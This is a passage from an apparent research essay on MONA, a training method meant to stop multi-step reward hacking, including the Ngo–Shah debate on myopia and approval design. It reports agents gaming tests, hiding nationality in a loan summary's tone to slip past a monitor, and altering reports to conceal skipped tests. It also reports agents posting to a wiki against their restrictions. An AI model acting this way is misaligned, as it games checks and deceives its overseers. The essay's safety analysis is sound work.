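They trained ten agents with each method, varying the random seed. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more of the measured reward than the MONA agents but did worse on high-quality tests that the agents never saw. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, for example, every test used the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. The MONA agents also tried this trick during training, but it never became their usual behavior.

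An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the tests are all correct, and the agent's code would pass 60% of a varied set and 100% of a trivial one. Ignoring length, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the trivial tests with 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and the varied ones with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. MONA credits both with 0.1. So MONA didn't teach the agent to cover the problem, since the first score didn't measure coverage. It preserved whatever habit the model already had of writing varied tests. A score for correctness may even favour easy tests slightly, because they are easier to get right, but any such effect was evidently weak in these runs.

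In the second task, the agent summarizes a loan application, and a frozen Gemini model deducts up to 1 point if the summary mentions or hints at the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepts or rejects the applicant using only that summary, and earns 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers labelled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then made everyone labelled "accept" Welsh and everyone labelled "reject" English. Nationality therefore always matches the label, while cash flow matches it only 70% of the time, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

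With five seeds for each method, MONA reached roughly that ceiling and ordinary reinforcement learning went well above it. Neither lost more than 0.002 points to the monitor. When the researchers swapped the applicants' nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely moved. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary described the ratio of debt to income as very low if the teacher was Welsh, but stressed how little money was left over if the teacher was English. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about the experiment, Farquhar says that even a person would find this hard to detect without seeing the two summaries side by side.

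A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor was not what drove the agent to secrecy. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that mentioning nationality earned points. The ordinary agent still left it out and encoded it covertly. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality before they trained it.

They also checked whether the trick needed both steps, by having an untrained copy of Gemini make the decision from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training the copy did almost as well as the agent, so the summaries were swaying even an untrained reader. Later the agent pulled ahead, which suggests that it had learned to use information in the second step that it had hidden in the first. The swapped nationalities are better evidence of a code than the size of this lead, because the MONA agent had a similar lead,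 of about 50% of its reward, just from writing neutral summaries that left the real decision to the second step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always find the multi-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues built a third task in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny. The agents experimented with hints and coded bids, but then settled on honest bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers blame the training setup and call the result inconclusive.

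The two main experiments isolate credit assignment because the feedback was identical. They don't vary what the approver sees, and they could hardly have tested the value of history, since each hack is set up in the first step, when there is no history to show. They also don't show that myopic optimization is enough regardless of where approval comes from, because hacking returned in the loan task when the approval came from simulated continuations.

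### Ngo's equivalence argument

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes no inherent difference to safety. The argument uses the *optimal action-value function*, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes step $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. This function satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big],$$

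where $s'$ is the next state. Now take any approval function $M(s,a)$ at all and define a reward by

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a').$$

Putting $M$ in place of $Q^*$ makes the first equation true, so $M$ is the optimal action-value function for this reward. Myopic training on $M$ and ordinary training on $R$ therefore have the same best policy.

A two-state version of the test-suite example illustrates the conversion. The report shows the skipped tests in the state "gaps" and hides them in the state "clean". The approvals are invented, and $\gamma$ is 0.5.

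| State and step | Next state | Approval $M$ | Best approval in next state | Equivalent reward $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps: leave the report alone | Gaps | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Gaps: alter the report | Clean | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.15 |
| Clean: restore the gaps | Gaps | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Clean: keep hiding them | Clean | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.25 |

An ordinary agent that leaves the report alone forever collects 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.075 + ... = 0.6, which is the original approval for leaving it alone. If the agent alters the report and then restores it at once, it collects −0.15 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.2, which is the original approval for altering it. Since 0.6 is more than 0.2, both agents leave the report alone.

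The equivalence is harmless here because the approvals are sensible, but it becomes a problem when the approver accurately forecasts a flawed reward. In the earlier four-step version, an approver who predicted all the reward to come would score the alteration 3.7 and the honest choice 2.1, so MONA would train the agent to make the alteration. Farquhar and colleagues present much the same result as a benefit. They prove that with ideal foresight in the approval, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. If that reward is hackable, the optimal policy may be to hack it.

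Ngo thinks that to train an agent that can compete with ordinary ones, approvers will have to work out what each step will lead to and judge whether that is good, which amounts to computing a reward in their heads. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the finished book would contain pro-AI propaganda. An approver who predicts the later paragraphs well enough to judge the first one has, in effect, read the propaganda.

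Shah accepted the equivalence but replied that errors in a reward do more damage than errors in approval. A small error in a reward can create an incentive for catastrophe, for instance because gaining power helps with almost any simple goal. An agent trained on approval gains power only if the approver likes the steps that lead to it, so small errors rarely create such an incentive. Shah's example was the boat-racing game in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which the boat went in circles to collect points, something a person approving each action wouldn't have approved.

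The table supports this. Mistakenly adding 1.1 to the reward for keeping the gaps hidden raises it from −0.25 to 0.85. An ordinary agent in the "clean" state now stays there and collects a total of 1.7. Altering the report is then worth −0.15 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 0.70, more than the 0.65 for leaving it alone first, so the agent alters the report to reach the mistaken reward. If the same 1.1 is added to the *approval* for hiding the gaps, a myopic agent that is already in the "clean" state will stay there. But in the "gaps" state the scores are still 0.6 and 0.2, so the agent never alters the report.

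Ngo answered that this counts mistakes in the wrong way, because a single flaw in how the approver thinks can distort the scores of many steps, including those that lead to the mistake. He added that a supervisor who watched just as closely could have withheld *reward* for circling. Shah largely agreed with the second point but thought people are better at judging actions than at designing rewards. By the end, they broadly agreed that their main difference was whether people can approve of an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah thought people could, at least if the overseer is more capable than the agent, which might be possible with help from other AI systems.

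Another participant in the discussion objected that the equivalence proves too much. Every policy, even one that acts at random, is optimal for *some* reward, so showing that an approval-trained agent maximizes a reward doesn't show that it is dangerous.

The equivalence shows that short-sighted optimization isn't safe by itself and that the safety has to come from the approvals, but the choice of method still matters. To get the reward that reproduces MONA's behaviour, designers would have to collect the approvals first and then subtract, at each step, the best score available at the next. Nobody did that in the two experiments, where both methods received the same imperfect feedback and produced different results. Ngo also limits the equivalence to agents that can't influence their own training process. Unlike a myopic agent, an ordinary agent that can inflate its later scores has an incentive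 to steer towards the point where it can do so.

### Plans that reward did not teach

Theorem 3.1 concerns incentives from training, but an agent may carry out a scheme for other reasons. It may have picked up the pattern from the human writing it was first trained on, or learned a goal that matched its rewards in training but diverges from them in other situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but does not guarantee that none occur. They add that a model may pursue hacks its reinforcement learning never encouraged if developers succeed in giving it a "character".

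A hack can also arise by accident, when its first step happens to score well for unrelated reasons. Farquhar and colleagues show that this possibility rules out any simple proof that a short optimization horizon prevents long hacks. They consider accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search, because schemes that look good over a long period but turn out badly are hard to find by chance.

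Byrnes similarly argues that step supervision directly reduces the risk that developers reward the wrong thing, but that any effect on misgeneralized goals is more speculative. For an AI that plots to seize power for reasons of its own, Byrnes wants "a plan, not a hope". One candidate is to set traps that tempt the AI into failed attempts and then penalize it for them, while somehow making sure that it learns to dislike plotting and not just getting caught. Even if this worked, the safety would come from that training rather than from step supervision.

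Researchers disagree about how likely such plans are. In a June 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said that developers were running reinforcement learning over trajectories of a week at most, so the natural prediction was that models would learn to grab short-term reward. Shah said that no argument rules out deception learned on short tasks generalizing to long ones, but that we shouldn't expect it by default.

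*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) is more pessimistic. It compares a policy that always obeys a norm with one that breaks it wherever nobody would notice. Training removes the violations that trainers notice, while the rest keep earning reward. Where the rewards don't decide between the two policies, the outcome depends on the model's existing tendencies. A preference for simple rules favours consistent obedience, but a preference for reusing existing skills favours the conditional policy, because language models can already often tell when someone is testing them.

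The argument for giving the approver context applies again to plans of this kind. Suppose an agent arrives at step 2 already disposed to hide the skipped tests. Whether MONA weakens that disposition depends entirely on how the approver scores the step. An approver who knows about step 1 scores the alteration below the honest choice, so training discourages it, but one who doesn't know scores it above, so training makes it more likely. Farquhar and colleagues did use MONA to train an agent out of a hack it started with, but this was in a small gridworld, and the approvals came from a policy that already knew the right behaviour. Once training is over, the lack of an incentive to plan doesn't stop a plan the agent already has, so an approver who decides whether steps may run has to recognize that plan.

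### Hacks within a single step

Hacks that fit inside one step also remain. In the programming task, the agent could write code that checks for each test input and returns the stored answer. That takes only the second step, so cutting the link between steps doesn't discourage it. (The penalty for long code did.)

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect, and advise designers to shrink the step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. Any hack that still fits inside one step must not be able to do unacceptable harm. But with smaller steps, some harm that would have been visible within one step now comes from how several steps combine. If the four actions of the test-suite example were one long script, an approver could see the skipped tests and the altered report together. When they are four separate steps, later reward no longer reinforces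 the scheme, but an approver without the history can't see all of it. So a designer who follows this advice may need to show the approver more of the history.

### What the approver cannot foresee

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, a brilliant move that first looked like a blunder to top players. An approver judging moves one by one would have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. If training keeps an agent from learning harmful strategies its approver can't understand, it also keeps the agent from learning excellent strategies the approver can't understand. In Go that would be a pure loss, because winning is exactly what the designers want. But when the reward is unreliable, a baffling move that scores well may be a discovery or a hack,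 and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

This doesn't limit the agent to copying its approver. Let $\pi$ be an expert's policy, and suppose the approver scores each step by how well the expert would do from there on. MONA then chooses

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s)=\operatorname{argmax}_{a} Q_{\pi}(s,a),$$

the best single step to take before handing over to the expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which does this in every state earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. They call it a one-step improvement, where imitation is a zero-step one. An agent could also outdo its approver by working faster or on a larger scale.

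Ngo thought the drawback would be severe. Training AlphaGo needed only a rule for who had won. Ngo estimated that the project would have taken years or decades longer if someone had first needed to understand the merits of each move. Likewise, in everyday work, a trainer who isn't sure whether an email was a good idea can normally wait for the reply and let the algorithm use it to assign credit to the email, but under MONA the approver has to judge the email before the reply comes.

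Some of the loss occurs because approvers see too little, not because foresight is limited. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) works out when training on step scores preserves the behaviour that gives the best final outcome. Roughly, the best action must always score higher than every worse action. A score based only on the latest record can fail this test, because earlier evidence can change an action's value. Showing the approver the history therefore helps the agent do its job as well as making it safer, without revealing any outcome of the step.

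### From the 2025 advice to 2026

In their 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and patch reward hacking before it did serious harm, and better monitoring was an easier remedy. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which select for the bacteria that survive them.

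In a later exchange, a sceptic told Shah that developers should spend their effort on other safeguards unless MONA had only slight drawbacks or someone found good evidence of invisible long-term hacking with catastrophic consequences. Shah replied that MONA's benefit can be measurable even when the hacking is invisible. For example, a coding agent might learn to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. Its owners would blame the resulting failures on bad luck until they compared its code with a MONA agent's and found that the MONA agent's had fewer bugs. Shah also thought developers should practise using MONA early, because they would do it badly if they first tried it in an emergency.

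Most published training methods do not follow MONA. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) derives its step scores from whole trajectories and combines them with credit for the final result, both of which MONA forbids. For its scientific agent, *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) gives every part of a session the same credit for one final outcome, and uses judgments of single steps only to adjust how much positive credit a step receives. A search found only one new test of MONA from 2026, and it was small. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal approver in the gridworld with a learned one and saw no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time after very short training.

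The premise behind the 2025 advice has weakened. In early 2025 Shah said that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, let alone the multi-step kind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task allowed them to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post anyway, then asked each other for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident. It is unclear whether rewards for success had taught the agents to do this, so the incident isn't direct evidence for MONA. An approver who knew the rule against writing could probably have marked down the first post without seeing any history.

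However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds up, developers may be able to do without MONA for longer. But a test for cheating can count only the cheating that testers recognize, and Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for hacks that nobody recognizes.

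## Which context brings the long-term incentive back

Under MONA, the approver judges an email before the reply arrives. In a 2020 comment on Ngo's critique of myopic training, Shah suggested that trainers could instead let the agent finish, look at everything that happened, and then score each step separately. The algorithm would still reinforce each step based only on its own score, but the approver would no longer have to guess how things turn out. This would also be easy to do, since most modern reinforcement learning algorithms don't use rewards until the trajectory ends.

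Ngo replied that this would bring the original problem back. Suppose an agent's first ten steps mislead the approver into thinking the resulting state is wonderful. An approver who looks at that state before scoring any steps will score all ten higher, and training will strengthen all ten. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have done the same after one high reward for the tenth step. Stopping the algorithm from passing credit backwards makes little difference if the supervisor is, in Ngo's words, "basically doing the same credit assignment as the agent would".

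The two were also using "myopic" differently. Shah's arrangement is myopic in the sense that the algorithm passes no credit between steps, but not in the sense that nobody judges a step by its actual effects. Ngo argued that if people value myopia because it stops agents from steering towards wrongly rewarded states, they must not judge steps by their actual effects, whatever the algorithm does.

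Shah agreed that someone who is worried about manipulation over N steps shouldn't let the agent take N steps before evaluating, but added that rewards go wrong in many ways that don't involve manipulation. Ngo admitted that the original article had confused scoring a step after seeing its consequences with rewarding the consequences when they arrive, so that the algorithm passes the credit back. Ngo then asked why trainers shouldn't wait until the end of the trajectory to score its steps, and named this "semi-myopia". Ngo expected it to reduce performance less than full myopia but to leave approvers more open to manipulation, and neither tried to estimate how much more. Five years later, Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, ruled out semi-myopia.

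Another participant doubted that approvals could add up to a dangerous plan, since many more or less independent judgments would all have to go wrong in the same direction. Ngo answered that the judgments aren't independent if the approver judges every step by the same expected result. They are even less independent if the approver scores the steps after seeing the final state, because a single misleading final state can raise every score.

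### How much weight on the result is too much

A little hindsight is enough to bring the long-term incentive back, as some invented numbers for the programming task illustrate. The agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. An approver who judges only the tests gives thorough ones 0.8 and thin ones 0.6. The agent's code later passes half of the thorough tests and all of the thin ones.

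| How training scores the tests | Thorough tests | Thin tests |
|---|---|---|
| Approval only, with one-step credit | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Approval plus the later pass score (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 |
| Approval that includes half the pass score the approver saw, with one-step credit | 0.8 + 0.25 = 1.05 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10 |

The algorithm is as short-sighted in the bottom row as in the top one, but training still reinforces writing thin tests because the approver considered the later result when judging the earlier step.

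Half is more than it takes. Write $A$ for the approval a step would get without hindsight, $O$ for the result the approver later sees, and $w$ for the weight the approver gives that result. Training prefers the bad step when

$$w>\frac{A_{\text{good}}-A_{\text{bad}}}{O_{\text{bad}}-O_{\text{good}}}.$$

For the tests, the threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. In the test-suite example, altering the report earned an approval of 0.2 and a final reward of 3 points, while leaving it alone earned 0.6 and then 1 point, so the threshold is 0.4/2, or 0.2. The larger the reward from a scheme, the less hindsight it takes to reinforce it. The threshold is higher when the approver disapproves of the scheme more strongly. If thin tests had earned an approval of only 0.2 before the result was counted, the threshold would be 1.2, and even adding the whole pass score wouldn't have changed the preference. But approvers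 don't choose $w$ deliberately, and people who know a result tend to give it more weight than they realize.

Hindsight can also improve the scores. Suppose the approver sees how the code does on independent tests that the agent never touched, and the code passes 80% of them when the agent wrote thorough tests of its own and 40% when it wrote thin ones. Adding half the pass rate to each score gives 1.2 for thorough tests and 0.8 for thin ones, so the right choice leads by 0.4 instead of 0.2. The harm in the table came from letting the approver see a result that the agent had made easy to achieve. With the independent tests, however, ordinary reinforcement learning would also favor thorough tests, by 1.6 to 1.0, so developers who can trust the outcome measure that far have little need for MONA.

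The case for giving the approver hindsight is stronger when a hack fits into one step. Bad advice from a chatbot may sound excellent until the user acts on it, so *RLHS* proposes showing raters a simulation of what follows from the advice. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this addresses flattery, but for very capable future models they think it is safer to have the approver judge each step without hindsight and to deal with single-step hacks by other means.

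### Six ways to construct approval

An approver can see more or less of the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval score, roughly from safest to least safe. The further down the list, the more the score depends on what the agent achieves.

| How the approver arrives at the score | What training can still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the step helps | Only steps that serve the approver's own plan |
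| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Steps that the approver sees a reason for, rightly or wrongly |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team | Steps that the forecaster expects to pay off, including hacks |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | Steps that nudge the approver into completing a hack unawares |
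| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator, and scores the consequences | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality, and repeats the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

An approver who only approves of steps in their own plan must be able to carry out the whole task. Farquhar and colleagues consider this requirement too strict for most purposes. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising one. They expect that it will often be right for the approver to predict how useful a step will be assuming the agent carries on, and they built the approval in their main experiments this way.

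A ban on observed outcomes may not be enough if the approver relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders in the loan task haven't observed any outcomes, but they might notice that the tone of a summary gives away the applicant's nationality, correctly predict that the agent will earn a high reward, and bid the price up. The approver then passes on the high score without knowing the reason for it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem, because the traders get paid for accuracy and have no reason to report that the plan is a cheat. So the approver has to understand why the step is supposed to help, rather than rely on someone else's forecast, even an accurate one.

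Simulated continuations bring back the long-term incentive without contradicting Theorem 3.1. The theorem covers only real later states, which still have no influence on the score. But the step affects the simulated later states, which in turn affect the approval, and a step that steers the simulation towards a flattering result will usually steer reality the same way. When the agent itself finishes the task in the simulator, MONA's only remaining protection is that the agent earns nothing for exploiting features of the world that the simulator lacks. Farquhar and colleagues remark that one could just as well run ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator.

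Shah's 2020 suggestion belongs near the bottom of the table but not in the last row, because an approver who had watched the whole run could still mark down a step that led to a good result. How close it comes to the last row depends on the weight $w$.

Farquhar and colleagues left others to measure how safety changes along this list, and little work has been done on this since. Heath started from the list and built several imperfect approvers, but left both kinds of simulated continuation for future work.

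### When a frozen model finishes the task

Farquhar and colleagues ran the one direct experiment on approval that depends on outcomes. They used the loan task, where the agent summarizes an application and then decides on it from the summary alone. In this version, a frozen model, which training never changes, read each summary and made its own loan decision. The reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary, and each step was still credited only with its own reward.

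The hack returned under this design, although the optimization was as myopic as before. The design looks sensible because it is grounded in results and, since the frozen model makes the decision, the agent has no reason to leave messages for its later self. But the agent soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed.

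The frozen model didn't need to know a code, because a gloomy summary makes a reader more inclined to reject the applicant. Suppose that tone leads the frozen model to the "correct" decision 85% of the time. A slanted summary then earns 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average, whereas a neutral one can earn at most 0.4, so one-step training will favor the slanted summary. For the optimizer, slanting the summary has become a single-step hack, since the approval already accounts for everything the summary goes on to cause.

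This also suggests that the part of the original hack that had returned was swaying the reader, which the agent did early in ordinary training. Continuations by a frozen model can reward that, but not a private code between the agent's two steps, because the frozen model never learns the code.

The approval in this experiment was the result itself. No person or model looked at the frozen model's decision and then judged whether the summary was fair. The experiment therefore shows that short-sighted optimization offers no protection when approval equals a flawed outcome measure. It is weaker evidence about an approver who sees other information alongside the outcome and could discount the outcome.

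### Hindsight in current agent training

Several training methods published in 2026 deliberately use hindsight, because they are designed to improve credit assignment rather than to prevent hacking. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a language model as a critic after the fact. They add the successful outcome to the model's prompt, measure the probability it then assigns to each of the agent's actions, and give more credit to the more probable actions.

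The theory behind the method, which Zhang traces to work on reinforcement learning from 2019, multiplies a step's credit by

$$\rho=\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}.$$

The first fraction is how often the agent takes action $a$ in runs that end well, divided by how often it takes $a$ overall. By Bayes' rule, this equals the second fraction, the factor by which the action changes the chance of success.

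In the test-suite example, "success" means a report with no failures or gaps. Suppose the agent alters the report in 20% of attempts, and the final report is clean in 90% of those and 15% of the others. It is then clean in 30% of attempts overall. The multiplier is 0.90/0.30 = 3 for altering the report and 0.15/0.30 = 0.5 for leaving it alone. Accurate hindsight therefore triples the credit for the step that made the hack work, rather than crediting every step of a successful run equally.

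In practice, Tan and colleagues estimate the multiplier by comparing each action with the average for its run, and they set upper and lower limits on it. They also add a "do no harm" rule that cancels any negative hindsight signal in a successful run, so hindsight can only add to the credit of a step that led to success.

With a model of 7 billion parameters, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. These gains support Ngo's view that judging steps without their results is a real handicap, though the comparison was with a method that gives every step the same credit, not with an approver who makes forecasts. They aren't evidence either way about hacking, because on these benchmarks the environment itself checks whether the agent succeeded.

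Other methods estimate the same quantity differently. *GraphHCA* (2026) estimates the chance of success in each state and scores a step by the change in the logarithm of that chance, which equals the logarithm of $\rho$. A step that doubles the chance of success therefore gets the same credit whether it fixed the code or hid the failures. *TreeHCA* (2026) tries alternative continuations from points within a run and credits each turn according to how its continuations end. This resembles the table row in which the agent finishes the task in a simulator.

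### Whether history is itself an outcome

By step 3, the history includes the clean report from step 2. If that report makes the approver of step 3 more generous, the alteration might seem to have led to higher approval after all, and showing the approver the history might seem to bring back the long-term incentive just as showing outcomes does.

To test this, split the approval of step $a$ after history $h$ into two parts:

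$$r^A(h,a)=q(h,a)+b(h).$$

The part $q$ depends on which step the agent chooses. The part $b$ is a bonus or penalty that the approver gives for the history alone, whatever the agent does next. Under one-step credit the agent's best choice is

$$\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\big[q(h,a)+b(h)\big]=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\,q(h,a),$$

because $b(h)$ is the same for every option. Suppose that at step 3 editing the code is worth 0.5 and asking the programmers a question is worth 0.4. An approver who is pleased by the clean report adds 0.5 to both. The scores become 1.0 and 0.9, and the agent still edits the code. Step 2 keeps whatever score it had.

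Real algorithms don't compare every option. Many of them sample a step and adjust its probability in proportion to its score, so one might worry that the bonus strengthens whatever happened to follow a pleasing history. On average it doesn't. The expected push from the bonus is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[b(h)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\big]=b(h)\,\nabla\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h)=b(h)\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The probabilities of the options after a given history have to add up to 1, so a bonus shared by all the options can't raise every probability. In a small sample the bonus adds noise, which algorithms usually reduce by subtracting an average score.

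This changes as soon as credit reaches back even one step. With a horizon of two steps, the agent at step 2 maximizes

$$q(h_2,a_2)+\mathbb{E}\big[q(h_3,a_3)+b(h_3)\big],$$

and $h_3$ contains step 2 and its result. Altering the report now earns 0.2 for itself, 0.5 for the code edit that follows and 0.5 for the pleasing history, or 1.2 in total. Leaving it alone earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Without the bonus the honest choice would have won by 1.1 to 0.7. The approver knew about the skipped tests and disliked the alteration when judging it, but a little generosity one step later was enough to reverse the preference.

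The gridworld from Farquhar and colleagues shows how a longer horizon rewards preparation. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe, but they point out that in practice nobody knows in advance how many steps a hack needs. A horizon of more than one step also doesn't fully exclude later rewards, because they still affect how the agent will act within the horizon.

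The bonus also matters if developers select whole trajectories. They may score each step separately, add up the scores and keep only the runs with the highest totals for further training. A run in which step 2 produced a pleasing history then has an advantage at step 3 and perhaps at every later step. Training on the selected runs reinforces what the agent did at step 2 along with its other actions. The same happens, more slowly, when developers train several versions of an agent and keep the one with the highest total approval.

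*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test for this kind of leak. An agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it in the next round. With the discount factor set to zero, only the present round's reward should count and the agent should always defect. Simple learning algorithms did so. The researchers then added population-based training, in which several learners train side by side and copies of the top fifth periodically replace the bottom fifth. No learner is trained to value future rounds, but those that happen to cooperate earn more over time and get copied. Many learners ended up cooperating. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also failed the test some of the time, so setting the discount factor to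 zero isn't always enough to make a learner myopic.

Their remedy was to move each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it never benefits from its own groundwork. This worked in the simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendation. For step approval, a similar precaution would be to have the agent continue from histories that other agents produced.

As long as credit stays with its step and nobody selects on totals, showing the approver the history doesn't bring the long-term incentive back, because the history was already fixed when the agent chose the step. Showing a later outcome does bring it back, because the step being scored can influence that outcome. The history should change $q$, the comparison between the available steps, which is the whole benefit of showing it. For example, an approver who knows about the skipped tests scores the alteration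 0.2 instead of 0.7.

The same reasoning covers the current state of the files and records, if the approver sees them as they were just before the step. It also covers notes that the agent left earlier to make a later approver more favourable. Under one-step credit, the step in which the agent wrote such a note isn't rewarded for any later approval the note helps to bring about. The agent's argument for its current step is different, because it can affect that step's own score. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why a step is a good idea before the approver scores it. This doesn't reward longer schemes, but it makes single-step hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation raises the step's score.

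### What a late discovery cannot do

The algebra that makes history harmless also limits what the approver can do with it. Suppose that at step 4 the approver sees the whole history and understands what the skipped tests, the altered report and the edited code amount to together. The approver may want to punish the agent, but a penalty that applies equally to every action the agent could take at step 4 is just a negative $b(h)$, so it doesn't change what the agent learns.

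The approver can still influence the choice at step 4 by giving 0.9 to a message that discloses the altered report and 0.1 to one that says everything passes. This makes the agent more likely to disclose the alteration the next time it reaches step 4, but it doesn't change the scores for steps 1 to 3.

An approver who lowers the score of an earlier step because of what followed is using hindsight approval. A cautious designer might let hindsight reduce a score but never increase it. The misled approver in Ngo's objection could then do no damage by praising the steps that led to good-looking results. Ngo's article gives an example of useful hindsight of this kind. If an agent's plan changes sharply when the supervisor starts watching more closely, the original plan was probably manipulative, and a penalty could discourage the agent from making such plans.

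However, avoiding a penalty is worth as much to the agent as earning a reward of the same size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the approver of step 2 misses the significance of the alteration, and that the company later deducts 1 point from the step if anyone recognizes what the step did. The agent could also alter the report in a way that leaves fewer traces but looks slightly odd at the time.

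| Choice at step 2 | Approval at the time | Chance of later recognition | Score after expected blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the report alone | 0.60 | 0% | 0.60 |
| Alter it openly | 0.70 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Alter it and remove the traces | 0.68 | 5% | 0.63 |

Without blame, training favours the open alteration, which the company has an even chance of discovering. With blame, it favours the concealed one, which the company will probably miss. The deduction did make the open alteration unattractive, but the agent moved to better concealment instead of honesty. (In this case an approver who knew about the skipped tests when judging step 2 would have prevented both.)

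Blame can discourage concealment. The concealed alteration beats honesty here only if the chance of recognition is below 8%. A deduction of 10 points would lower that threshold to 0.8%, and the honest choice would then win. But heavy penalties also make false accusations more harmful. If the approver wrongly blames the honest choice 2% of the time, a 10-point deduction reduces its score from 0.60 to 0.40, and concealment wins again whenever the chance of recognition is below 2.8%. In Ngo's example, the penalty would likewise favour plans that don't visibly change when the supervisor pays attention.

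Deleting a discovered run from the training data has a similar effect, though it seems gentler. Training then reinforces the steps of a scheme only in runs where nobody noticed it, so the versions that escape notice become more likely relative to those that don't.

The approver can use the discovery more safely in the next attempt. An approver who now understands why the agent shouldn't alter the report after skipping tests can score that step 0.2 as soon as it comes up. The approver gives this score without waiting for the new attempt's result, so the agent can't raise it by hiding the result. Undiscovered schemes keep their approval, but the agent earns nothing extra for making them harder to discover.

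This works only if the approver has learned why a step is good or bad. An approver who scores steps by how often similar ones came before good results will, over repeated attempts, reproduce the value estimates of ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues therefore exclude methods that generate step scores automatically from outcomes. Heath's learned approver for the gridworld comes close to such a method. Using steps from sampled runs, Heath fitted one classifier to predict whether a step belongs to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belongs to a hack, and took the difference as the score. In the gridworld anyone can see whether the agent blocked the camera, so the labels are reliable. If the people labelling the runs couldn't recognize the hack, they would count it as a success, and the approver would learn to give high scores to the steps that lead to it.

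## How knowing the result changes judgement of a step

Hindsight reinforces a bad step only if the approver gives the result enough weight ($w$ above). Psychologists have measured something close to $w$ since the 1980s, mostly by asking people to judge doctors.

### People who know how it turned out

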